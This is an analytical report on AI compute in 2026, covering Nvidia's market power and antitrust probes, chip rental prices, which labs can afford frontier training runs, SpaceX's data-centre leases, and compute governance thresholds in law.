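| Accelerators | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | 4,000–5,600 |
| Ownership of AI computing power | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | 1,200–1,400 |

The TSMC figure is based on a share of at least 90%, which is probably conservative outside China. The index for HBM is at least 3,333 as long as three companies make all of it, because that is the value for three companies of equal size. If their shares were 50%, 30% and 20%, the index would be 3,800.

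Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of total accelerator computing power at over 60%, while Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives it about 70% of the market. Google's and Amazon's shares are less certain, but the computing power each company owns sets an upper limit. Until 2026 Google was the only direct customer for its TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so they made up at most the roughly 25% of the world's computing power that Google owned. Amazon's Trainium chips are similarly limited to the roughly 12% that Amazon owned. The index must be between about 4,000 and 4,400 if Nvidia has 60%, and between about 5,100 and 5,600 if it has 70%. The lower figure in each range assumes that Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese makers, led by Huawei, split the rest equally.

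These shares are based on rated 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI says that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and that Nvidia's are the most reliable and Trainium's the least. The result holds despite this uncertainty, because Nvidia's share alone adds 3,600 to the index at 60% and would add 2,500 at 50%.

The ownership figures also come from Epoch AI, by way of longform.social. Microsoft has the equivalent of just under 3.5 million H100s, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. The world total was about 20 million in the spring of 2026. If these four companies and Google together own 71% of that total, Google has about 5 million. The range assumes that no other company owns more than Oracle does.

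The evidence supports only an upper limit on the frontier labs' share of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes from tentative estimates that the labs still used less than half of all AI compute in May. Even if two labs split half of it evenly, they would add only 1,250 points to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of compute users. Epoch AI expects Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares to grow quickly.

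The accelerator index also depends on what counts as the market. A company buying chips for its own building mostly chooses between Nvidia and AMD, because Google and Amazon mainly rent out access to theirs. Assuming AMD sells a twelfth as much computing power as Nvidia, the index for these buyers is about 8,600. The index for China would be very different, since Nvidia says that it is "effectively foreclosed" from the data-center market there and that sales of Hopper chips to China made up less than 1% of its data-center revenue in the quarter to July.

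A high concentration index does not always come with the highest margin. TSMC has a larger share of its market than Nvidia has of its own, but its gross margin is lower, at 66%. Part of the difference is accounting, since TSMC's costs include its factories and Nvidia has none.

### How much power do Nvidia's customers have?

A few very large buyers can sometimes hold down a dominant seller's prices. Libnanews' *Nvidia: Who buys its data centre equipment?* (2026) reports that Nvidia's three largest direct customers accounted for 14%, 11% and 11% of its revenue in the quarter to October 2026. In the quarter to July 2025, two direct customers alone accounted for 23% and 16%. Nvidia gives shares only for customers above 10%, so the current HHI of its direct customers can only be narrowed to a range of 440 to 1,050, which is low.

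However, direct customers are often companies that build servers for others. Nvidia says some of its indirect customers, who buy through these builders, may each account for 10% or more of revenue. It also estimates that one "AI research and deployment company", a phrase OpenAI uses for itself, contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting from Nvidia's cloud customers.

The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-center sales has fallen to 56%, and Fortune reports that Colette Kress told investors in August that growth was spreading beyond them. But Nvidia's July accounts attribute part of the growth in its other data-center sales to hyperscalers that rent from AI clouds. If Microsoft rents GPUs from a neocloud, Nvidia records the sale under the neocloud. Demand is therefore more concentrated than the 56% suggests, though Nvidia does not publish enough to calculate by how much.

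### What protects Nvidia's position?

Nvidia's CUDA platform matters most to people who cannot write their own low-level software. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts which chips AI papers mention, and projects that Nvidia's will account for 44,715 of 49,339 mentions this year, or 91%, far above the company's share of computing power. Some of the gap is due to software and some to availability, since universities can buy Nvidia cards but not TPUs. The largest labs publish little about their hardware, so the count reflects ordinary researchers' use of chips better than that of Nvidia's biggest customers.

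Labs can write their own software, but Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that they still need help. Nvidia assigns many engineers to the labs, and he said their work often makes a model run two or three times as fast. Doubling the speed of a 100,000-GPU fleet in effect adds another 100,000 GPUs. A rival with cheaper chips but fewer engineers would struggle to match that.

Nvidia also releases a new generation of chips every year, with Rubin Ultra due in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. A custom chip that takes three years to design has to beat whatever Nvidia is selling by then, which is much harder than beating today's chip.

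Nvidia's newest protection is reserved supply. Its supply and capacity commitments grew from $4.9 billion in January 2023 to $95 billion in January 2026, according to Realtid's *Nvidias dolda miljardrisk*. By October they were $390 billion, under a somewhat broader definition. Most of the latest increase went to multi-year memory contracts. When Patel asked whether these commitments were Nvidia's real advantage, Huang replied that others would find them hard to make. He argued that suppliers invest in new capacity because they know Nvidia can sell whatever they make.

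Huang is probably right that Nvidia's orders lead suppliers to build more. But until the new plants open, AMD and Google cannot buy the memory that Nvidia has reserved. The net effect on rivals depends on how much of the $390 billion pays for capacity that nobody would have built otherwise, and that is hard to tell because the contracts are private.

### What weakens it?

The hyperscalers all design their own accelerators now. Tom's Hardware reports projections that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. Their shipments are projected to grow 44.6%, compared with 16.1% for GPUs sold on the open market. If both growth rates continued, custom chips would pass half of all shipments in 2031. But server counts are a crude measure, because one GPU rack now does the work of many older servers. Nvidia's data-center revenue grew 110% in the year to October, so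 its share of spending has not obviously fallen.

Labs that can use several makers' chips are a more direct threat to Nvidia. Patel pointed out that two of the three best models at the time, Claude and Gemini, had been trained on TPUs, and that Anthropic had just signed a deal with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of them. OpenAI has agreed to use AMD's chips and is designing its own. Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend" and said it accounted for all the growth in TPUs and Trainium. That seems inconsistent with Google's use of TPUs for Gemini. Even if Anthropic were the only exception, it would still be a threat to Nvidia because it is among the world's largest buyers of computing power.

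So far, the shortage has hidden the effect of this competition on prices. A lab that can switch suppliers would normally threaten to do so to get a discount, but when every supplier has sold out, it buys from all of them. In November an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its share against custom chips, and Kress largely avoided the question, Tom's Hardware reports.

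### Nvidia's investments in its customers

Nvidia's shareholdings in other companies were worth $109.7 billion on October 25, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). They were worth $35 billion in January. Most of the increase came in the six months to July, when Nvidia bought $42.4 billion of shares, sold $7.2 billion, and made $23.7 billion in gains on its holdings, according to its accounts. Its investments in frontier labs total nearly $50 billion (Fortune), including up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic.

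Michael Burry calls the arrangement circular, because a customer can spend Nvidia's investment on Nvidia's chips. The Financial Times' Lex column describes it as "back-to-back" instead. The $42.4 billion equals 24% of Nvidia's revenue over the same six months. That is an upper limit on the share of sales that new investments could have paid for, since some of the money went to companies that are not customers.

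Nvidia also guarantees its customers' debts and leases, up to a maximum of $118 billion. The largest guarantee covers up to $105 billion of lease and power payments at an Ohio campus that SB Energy is building for OpenAI. The campus will have nine buildings with 4.25 gigawatts of capacity, and OpenAI will lease them for 20 years. The guarantee for each building starts when the building is ready and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. The first starts in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, which begins in early 2028. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that Nvidia said in November it had not yet made any payment on its guarantees.

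The argument that this money widens competition is that without it, more GPUs would go to the hyperscalers, and startups would have fewer companies to rent from. Nvidia argues that AI clouds and labs have plenty of demand but not the credit rating to finance data centers, while the hyperscalers need no help. Huang also says that Nvidia avoids picking winners by investing in all the leading labs.

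Google and Amazon invested in Anthropic before Nvidia did, and Huang says that Anthropic used their chips in return. He regrets that Nvidia could not do the same at the time. Nvidia became Anthropic's third main supplier of accelerators when Anthropic agreed in late 2025 to use a gigawatt of Nvidia systems. In that case, Nvidia's investment probably increased competition between chipmakers.

The Ohio guarantee is the best example on the other side. Huang estimates that Nvidia earns about $40 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, equipping the whole site once would bring in $170 billion in revenue and, at a 72% margin, about $120 billion in gross profit. That profit is more than Nvidia could lose on the guarantee, and OpenAI would need to replace the chips at least once in 20 years. The comparison makes Nvidia's position look better than it is, because a tenant that stopped paying rent would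 probably stop buying chips too. Even so, few rivals could afford to offer the same terms.

Cheaper credit works like a discount that only Nvidia can give. In the earlier $57,500 GPU example, cutting the interest rate on a five-year loan from 15% to 9.75% saves a neocloud about $2,000 a year. If Nvidia's backing made that much difference, a rival without it would have to cut its price by about $7,000 per chip to compete. Nvidia is now arranging with large investment firms to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure, and may guarantee part of the equipment's future value.

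How much this exclusivity closes off the market depends on the site's size. The Ohio site equals about a fifth of the four largest cloud companies' current capacity, but that total will be much larger by the time the site is finished. One exclusive site is unlikely to keep AMD out of the market. A neocloud that depends on Nvidia for equity, guarantees and scarce chips may avoid rival hardware even if no contract requires it to, and a regulator would find that much harder to prove than an exclusive contract.

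### The antitrust inquiries

The US Department of Justice has been investigating Nvidia since the Biden administration. In October 2026 Reuters reported that the department's recent questions covered Nvidia's acquisitions, investments and sales practices, and whether the company had pressured customers (NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*). The department is also asking whether Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open AI models, would give it control of a basic distribution channel. Nvidia says the site will keep supporting other companies' chips.

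Officials have also considered whether Nvidia offered more GPUs to customers who bought its networking equipment and its Groq chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*. If Nvidia did so in a shortage, it would be using its strength in GPUs to sell other products, and customers would find it hard to refuse. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, an inference chip startup, for $20 billion and hired Groq's leaders, but Groq continues as a separate company. International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Fall 2.4% As DOJ Probes Whether $20B Groq Deal Dodges* relays a Bloomberg report that the Justice Department is reviewing whether the two companies chose this structure to limit antitrust scrutiny.

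The investigation also covers the smaller purchases of SchedMD, whose software schedules work on supercomputers, and Run:ai, whose software shares GPUs between jobs (Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*). Both tools help customers get more out of their chips, and rivals' customers use such tools too. The department has not sued and may never do so. A separate criminal investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data center company that officials suspect of diverting chips to China (NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*).

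European inquiries are less advanced. Nvidia said in its August filing that regulators in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, among others, have sent broad requests for information about its GPU sales, supply allocation and investments in model developers. The requests do not accuse Nvidia of anything.

The French Competition Authority raided Nvidia's offices in 2023. In a June 2024 opinion on generative AI, it raised concerns about the industry's dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in AI clouds such as CoreWeave. According to the August filing, it is now asking whether gaming GPUs and data-center GPUs are separate product categories. This looks like an early step, since regulators usually define a market before they measure a company's share of it.

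China has gone furthest, publishing a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the conditions its regulators set for approving the purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. The regulators said Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them weaker chips. US export rules banned Nvidia from selling the stronger ones in China, so it could not have satisfied both governments. Nvidia could face fines or restrictions on its networking business in China, but as of August 2026 there was no final decision.

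These inquiries mainly concern what Nvidia may have done to control customers and rivals, not high prices. Nvidia's margin is not evidence of such conduct.

### What would distinguish scarcity from abuse?

A monopolist can raise prices by making less than it could. Nvidia shows little sign of doing this, since it has more than tripled its supply commitments in six months and expects sales to grow about 75% next fiscal year. Evidence of withholding would include canceled wafer orders, or finished GPUs kept in storage while customers with completed data centers waited. Nvidia had $31.6 billion of inventory in July, about 17 weeks' worth at its rate of sales, but much of that was probably parts and unfinished systems for Rubin, which was about to ship.

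Whether Nvidia uses all the memory it has reserved would also matter. If it left some unused, or resold it, while AMD or Google had to cut production for lack of memory, the reservations would look like a way to keep memory from rivals. Using all of it would fit Huang's explanation.

Exclusive terms already exist in Ohio, but it is unclear how common such terms are. As guarantor, Nvidia has an ordinary reason to want its own hardware on the site. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia may take over the lease, and a building full of Nvidia racks is more useful to it. That reason would not justify similar terms for customers who get no guarantee. Nvidia's contracts with neoclouds would show whether it asks for such terms.

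The hardest thing to establish is whether Nvidia punishes customers who buy or build other chips. The early Rubin deliveries to Google and Microsoft suggest that it does not punish the largest ones, but smaller customers have less bargaining power. Investigators could test this by checking whether, among customers who ordered the same product in the same month and had sites ready, those who also bought AMD chips or another company's networking equipment waited longer. The Department of Justice can demand the order and delivery dates from Nvidia.

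## Who can still train a frontier model when chips are scarce?

Five American companies probably use more computing power to develop AI than anyone else, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, are adding it faster than the rest of the industry. Other developers can still train good models, but later. Between October 2025 and April 2026, H100 contract rents also rose enough to shrink the training run that a fixed budget buys by almost a third.

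### What a frontier run takes

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Assuming H100s did the work at 40% of their top speed, the run took about 350 million GPU-hours, or 200,000 GPUs for 72 days. At that month's one-year rental rate of $1.85 per GPU-hour, it would have cost about $640 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts a similar cost from Epoch AI's data, with the most expensive run now costing hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as in 2023.

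Since 2020, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year and the cost 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Cost has grown more slowly because, with better chips, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year. If Grok 4 was on the trend, a training run at the end of 2026 would take about ten times as many operations as Grok 4 did and cost almost $4 billion. The largest known data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s and would need about three months for such a run. Labs publish little about their newest models, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has done a run of that size.

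Epoch AI finds that longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Labs can't keep lengthening runs forever. Assuming that share is measured on a log scale, training compute would grow about 2.9-fold a year if runs stopped getting longer, unless labs used more chips at once to compensate.

The final training run is also a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A company that wants to lead therefore needs to spend around ten times the cost of the final run.

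Most newcomers have to rent a cluster because building one takes too long for a company that is already behind. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, and at the current trend the largest training runs grow about 30-fold in that time.

### How much compute the labs use

Epoch AI's finding that the top labs use less than half of the world's AI compute is based on separate estimates for each lab. The latest estimates, for December 2025, come from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column assumes 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide.

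| Lab | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's GPU count from the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI said its data centers drew at the end of 2025. Epoch AI divided that figure by the power each Nvidia GPU needs in a server, using Nvidia's sales to guess the mix of GPU models. As a check, it divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by rental prices and got almost the same answer, 1.64 million.

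The figure for Anthropic is derived from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. A rival's estimate is weak evidence, but a single Amazon campus in Indiana built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere.

For Google, Epoch AI had to work out how much of the company's fleet its AI lab gets:

D = F × (c × a + (1 − c) × b)

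Google has about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running, and Alphabet's finance chief said around half of that capacity serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or about 46% of the total. Its estimate for Meta is rougher still, and assumes that Meta uses about half of its chips to choose posts and advertisements.

The five labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but owners need time to install them. If installation takes three months, 16 million were running and the labs used 38% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and the labs' share would be 51%, though this is an overestimate because Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running. The labs therefore probably used less than half of the running chips, but this isn't certain. Recommendation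 systems, smaller developers, image and video generators, and research in areas like biology and robotics probably use much of the rest.

OpenAI and Anthropic are raising their share. If a group's compute grows by a factor of g a year and the world's by a factor of w, its share after t years is:

sₜ = s₀ × (g / w)ᵗ

Epoch AI assumes that the two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and that their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share would be 36% after two years and 84% after five. Eventually they would have little left to take from other users, and their compute could grow only as fast as world supply. For the labs' compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year from about $1 trillion, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Progress would continue even if compute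 growth slowed, because even flat spending adds chips each year.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects this sooner. In August he told Dwarkesh Patel that the two labs would take about 30% of new capacity in 2026 and as much as 40% to 50% in 2027 (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*). He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. If the labs took 30%, 45% and 50% of those additions, they would get 44% of the total. They would need about two thirds of 2028's new capacity to get a majority. Newer chips do more computing per watt, though, so the labs' share of computing power would be higher than their share of electricity.

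### SpaceX rents out its data centers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built Colossus 1 in Memphis to train Grok. It converted an existing factory and had the first cluster running in 122 days. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and by May it had moved Grok's training to Colossus 2 and leased the whole of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

Spare capacity was only part of the reason SpaceX rented out Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the building to its other sites. Colossus 1 holds more than 220,000 GPUs, a mix of H100s, H200s and GB200s (The Deep Dive, *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*). Mixing chips slows a training run because the fast chips wait for the slow ones. It matters less for answering subscribers'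 requests, which was Anthropic's main plan for the site.

Google signed its own lease weeks later. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the June terms for both tenants, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares them with the terms Anthropic filed in October.

| | Anthropic, June | Anthropic, October | Google |
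|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 325,000 | Not disclosed | 110,000 |
| Rent per month | $1.25 billion | $3.1 billion from December | $920 million |
| Rent per GPU-hour | $5.27 | – | $11.46 |
| Lease runs until | May 2029 | 2029 | June 2029 |
| Either side may give 90 days' notice | After three months | From January and March 2027 | After December 31, 2026 |

The rent per GPU-hour is the monthly payment divided by the number of GPUs and by 730 hours. For Google that is $920 million / (110,000 × 730), or about $11.50. Google appears to pay more than twice as much per GPU-hour as Anthropic did, but all of its GPUs are GB200s and GB300s. If Anthropic paid Google's rate for the 105,000 GPUs it rented outside Colossus 1, the remaining $370 million a month would be $2.31 per GPU-hour for the older site, close to the H100 contract price in April. The true split is unknown, and some GPUs in Colossus 1 are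 GB200s, but the two leases may have similar rates for similar GPUs.

Dwarkesh Patel calculated that Google was paying SpaceX about twice the spot price for compute. He thinks labs pay extra because they need large blocks of chips and security for their model weights and customers' data, which spot rentals don't offer. Google called the lease bridge capacity for its business product, Gemini Enterprise, according to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*. Google owns more AI chips than any other company, but about half of them serve its cloud customers, including Anthropic.

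The 90-day exits make the headline totals misleading. The original Anthropic lease was worth nearly $45 billion over three years, but either side could have left after about six months, by which time Anthropic would have paid at most $7.5 billion. Musk said SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX told regulators it could easily find other tenants because frontier compute was scarce. Sridhar Tayur, who teaches operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out tenants could also leave if they found something cheaper.

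The October agreement runs longer and commits Anthropic to as much as $120.5 billion. But Anthropic would have to pay only about $12 billion to $19 billion between the start of December and the earliest exit dates in April and May 2027.

SpaceX now rents out its chips, and a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic supplied 34.5% of its $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter. At full rates, Anthropic and Google together would pay about $12 billion a quarter, or 56% of SpaceX's revenue if its other revenue stayed the same. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, SpaceX already makes more than half its money by renting out compute.

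In August Musk renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to a New York Times report cited in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*. He asked engineers to justify the GPUs they used and told them to put revenue per GPU ahead of benchmark scores. SpaceX dropped its AI companions in September and disbanded the 60-person team behind its image generator in November.

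Repeating the Grok 4 run on GB200s would take about 137 million GPU-hours, and SpaceX would give up about $1.6 billion in rent at Google's rate. That is two and a half times what the original run would have cost at 2025 prices. SpaceX's November price cut did not apply to these leases. SpaceX has nevertheless continued training, and said in its May prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), that Grok 5 was training at Colossus 2.

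### What sellers ask for

When demand exceeds a provider's supply of GPUs, the provider can choose customers on more than price. It can require a long contract, a large prepayment, a minimum cluster size and a customer whose credit its lenders trust.

A five-year contract for 24,000 GB300s, the low end of what labs sign for, costs $4.2 billion at SemiAnalysis' August 2025 survey price of $3.96 per GPU-hour. If the provider wants 20% in advance, the tenant must pay more than $800 million before using the chips. Companies that can't do this need a hyperscaler to lease the cluster and sublet it to them, or a guarantee like the one Nvidia gave for OpenAI's Ohio site.

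Short leases are easier to get but cost more per hour. In August, Nebius and CoreWeave were promoting short-term deals while Amazon favored long ones, according to The Information's *Nebius and CoreWeave Tout Short-Term Cloud Deals, While AWS Goes Long*. When spot prices are far above contract prices, a neocloud has good reason to keep some GPUs for customers who pay by the month.

### Four buyers

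A lab with fast-growing revenue can correct a planning mistake within months if it pays enough. Anthropic entered 2026 short of compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had avoided large commitments because he feared bankruptcy if revenue disappointed, and in March Dylan Patel called this a serious mistake compared with OpenAI's approach. Then Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in one quarter. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that Anthropic rented Colossus 1 and immediately raised customers' usage limits. It signed $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months (The Information), about eight times its annualized revenue in July.

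A start-up with $50 million for compute has a much harder time. At April's one-year price of $2.40 an hour, it can rent 21 million H100-hours, compared with 29 million at the October 2025 price. At 40% of top speed, 21 million hours provides about 3 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than GPT-4's training used and 6% of what Grok 4's used. To finish in three months, the start-up would need nearly 10,000 H100s in one place. If the provider insists on a one-year contract, that cluster costs about $200 million, four times the budget. The start-up could instead rent 2,400 GPUs and train for a full year, but frontier models will have advanced by then. Or it could sign for the larger cluster and sublet it for the other nine months, which makes sense financially only if rents stay high enough.

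A university group with a $100,000 grant can't train a frontier model. At November's posted price of $3.92 per GPU-hour, it can rent eight H100s for about four months and do roughly 1/14,000 of the computation in the Grok 4 run. That is enough to adapt or study an open-weight model. Buying may be better value than renting. A used eight-GPU server sold for $150,000 to $180,000 early this year, while renting the same GPUs on demand costs about $275,000 a year. A group that keeps the server busy, and whose university pays for power, would therefore save money within eight months. Used prices may have risen since then, and grants often have rules about equipment.

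Chinese labs face the same rents with less revenue and, because of export controls, fewer chips to choose from. China's six leading AI firms together earn around $10 billion a year from AI, about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn combined (Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*), and Dylan Patel thinks China gets less than 10% of new compute. But a lab can do a lot with a small cluster. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The 64 H200 servers on offer in northwest China this autumn would need about seven and a half months for the same work. At $3.40 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $9.5 million, compared with $5.6 million at the $2 that DeepSeek assumed. Neither figure includes earlier experiments.

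### Do better models outbid everyone else?

Dylan Patel argues that compute goes to the companies with the best models because they earn the most from each chip. A megawatt of compute costs $10 million to $15 million a year, and Anthropic's annual revenue per megawatt has reached $50 million. At SemiAnalysis' conversion of about 480 GB300s per megawatt, the cost is $2.40 to $3.60 per GPU-hour and the revenue is $11.90. Serving an open-weight model brings in enough to cover that cost, but a company that earns $4 an hour from a GPU can't match an $8 bid from Anthropic.

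The winners can then spend the profit on training a better model, which raises their revenue per chip again. Dwarkesh Patel expects catching up to become much harder once models can do a software engineer's job, because a newcomer without revenue would have to pay chip rents based on what the leaders earn.

He also describes what economists call the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same fixed cost to two goods makes the better one relatively cheaper. Suppose a strong model needs one GPU-hour for a task and a weak model needs two. At $2 an hour, the strong model saves the customer $2. At $20 an hour, it saves $20, so its owner can charge a much larger premium. Low-value uses, such as short AI-generated videos, would disappear.

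Market prices suggest that bidding has already pushed rents close to what a leading lab can earn from a GPU. Google's $11.46 an hour is almost all of the $11.90 that Dylan Patel gives as Anthropic's best result, and the B300's implied price in late November was $10.85. A lab that paid those rents for every GPU would have almost nothing left for research. Anthropic's margins are high largely because it pays much less for the capacity it contracted earlier. This favors established labs over newcomers, but their advantage shrinks as old contracts expire, unless revenue per chip keeps rising.

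Dylan Patel acknowledges some limits. To take 70% of new compute in 2028, the two labs would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt, and Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell that much. In August he thought safety reviews and regulation were slowing the labs, since both labs were holding back their strongest models while competitors caught up. Customers also keep most of the value the models create, so revenue per chip is well below what the chip's work is worth.

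### Catching up with less

The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a slightly longer gap than in October 2025. At fivefold growth a year, the compute used in the largest training runs grows 1.7-fold in four months. If compute alone determined model quality, developers with a small fraction of the leaders' chips should be much further behind.

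Followers save money because they can skip most of the experiments that the leaders paid for and use better training methods. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continues, the start-up with 3 × 10^25 operations could match Grok 4 about 32 months after its release, in early 2028. The leading models would be far more capable by then, but many customers may not need them.

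So far, though, customers have paid heavily for a lead of a few months. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $105 billion in August, while every other company that mainly develops models was below $1 billion when last measured. If agents become good enough that four more months of progress no longer matters to most buyers, the leaders' revenue per chip, and the rent they could offer, would fall toward everyone else's.

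More or newer chips do not guarantee a better model either. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's computing power, and roughly half of Anthropic's capacity was Amazon's Trainium2, which does less work per watt than Blackwell. By the end of July Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion and OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion. Some of that gap is due to accounting, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its share.

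SpaceX trained the largest known model, and within a year it was renting out the data center it had built for Grok. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute, more than OpenAI rented, and spent $15 billion to bring in the head of the data company Scale AI. Meta is now reportedly in talks to lease computing power to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years. If Meta signs, three of the five labs in Epoch AI's table will belong to companies that rent chips to Anthropic.

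## What does scarcity change for compute governance?

Governments can try to control AI through models, data, people or chips. In compute governance, they monitor, restrict or allocate computing power to influence who can build and run AI systems. A shortage strengthens this approach because a company turned away by an approved seller has few alternatives. The shortage also makes breaking the rules more profitable.

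Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make the standard case for governing AI through compute. Regulators can detect large clusters, which draw tens of megawatts and can cover several football fields. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, but talent is much harder to quantify. And a few companies, such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, dominate the steps needed to make the chips.

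They add that the approach works better when a given capability takes a lot of compute, each unit of compute is expensive, and training needs a large data center. Long-run trends weaken all three conditions. The shortage has reversed the price trend for now, with the one-year rent for an H100 rising 41% between October 2025 and April 2026. But four months of better algorithms would offset that increase if the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024.

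### How well can regulators find the chips?

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15%, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Satellites can still find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, largely because AI data centers need so much cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says it is uncertain whether 1,000 chips could be found and that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

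Small sites matter more if developers can combine them. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated training runs spread across many small clusters with ordinary internet connections. He concludes that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data center, but that a developer could exceed some legal thresholds using sites too small to register. His simulator extrapolates from smaller published experiments, so the result is less certain for very large runs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the internet scholar Milton Mueller argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general.

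Scarcity makes it more expensive to evade oversight by spreading out a run. Rahman estimates that spreading out a run of 10^25 operations costs about three times as much as doing it in one place, so any increase in chip prices adds about three times as much to an evader's costs as to an honest developer's. The cost also rises steeply for larger runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips from the factory through each resale instead of searching for buildings.

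### Thresholds in law

Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain number of operations. The table shows the cost of reaching three thresholds with H100s running at 40% of top speed, based on SemiAnalysis' one-year rental prices.

| Threshold | Status in December 2026 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24, draft treaty | Proposal for a ban | $1.2 million | $1.7 million |
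| 10^25, EU AI Act | Law | $11.8 million | $16.7 million |
| 10^26, California's SB 53 | Law | $118 million | $167 million |

The European law requires safety evaluations above its threshold. California's requires developers to report incidents and be open about their safety practices. Its fines go up to $1 million, less than 1% of the cost of the smallest covered run. A US executive order that lapsed in January 2025 required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations and clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would set federal safety standards for powerful models, is still under revision (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

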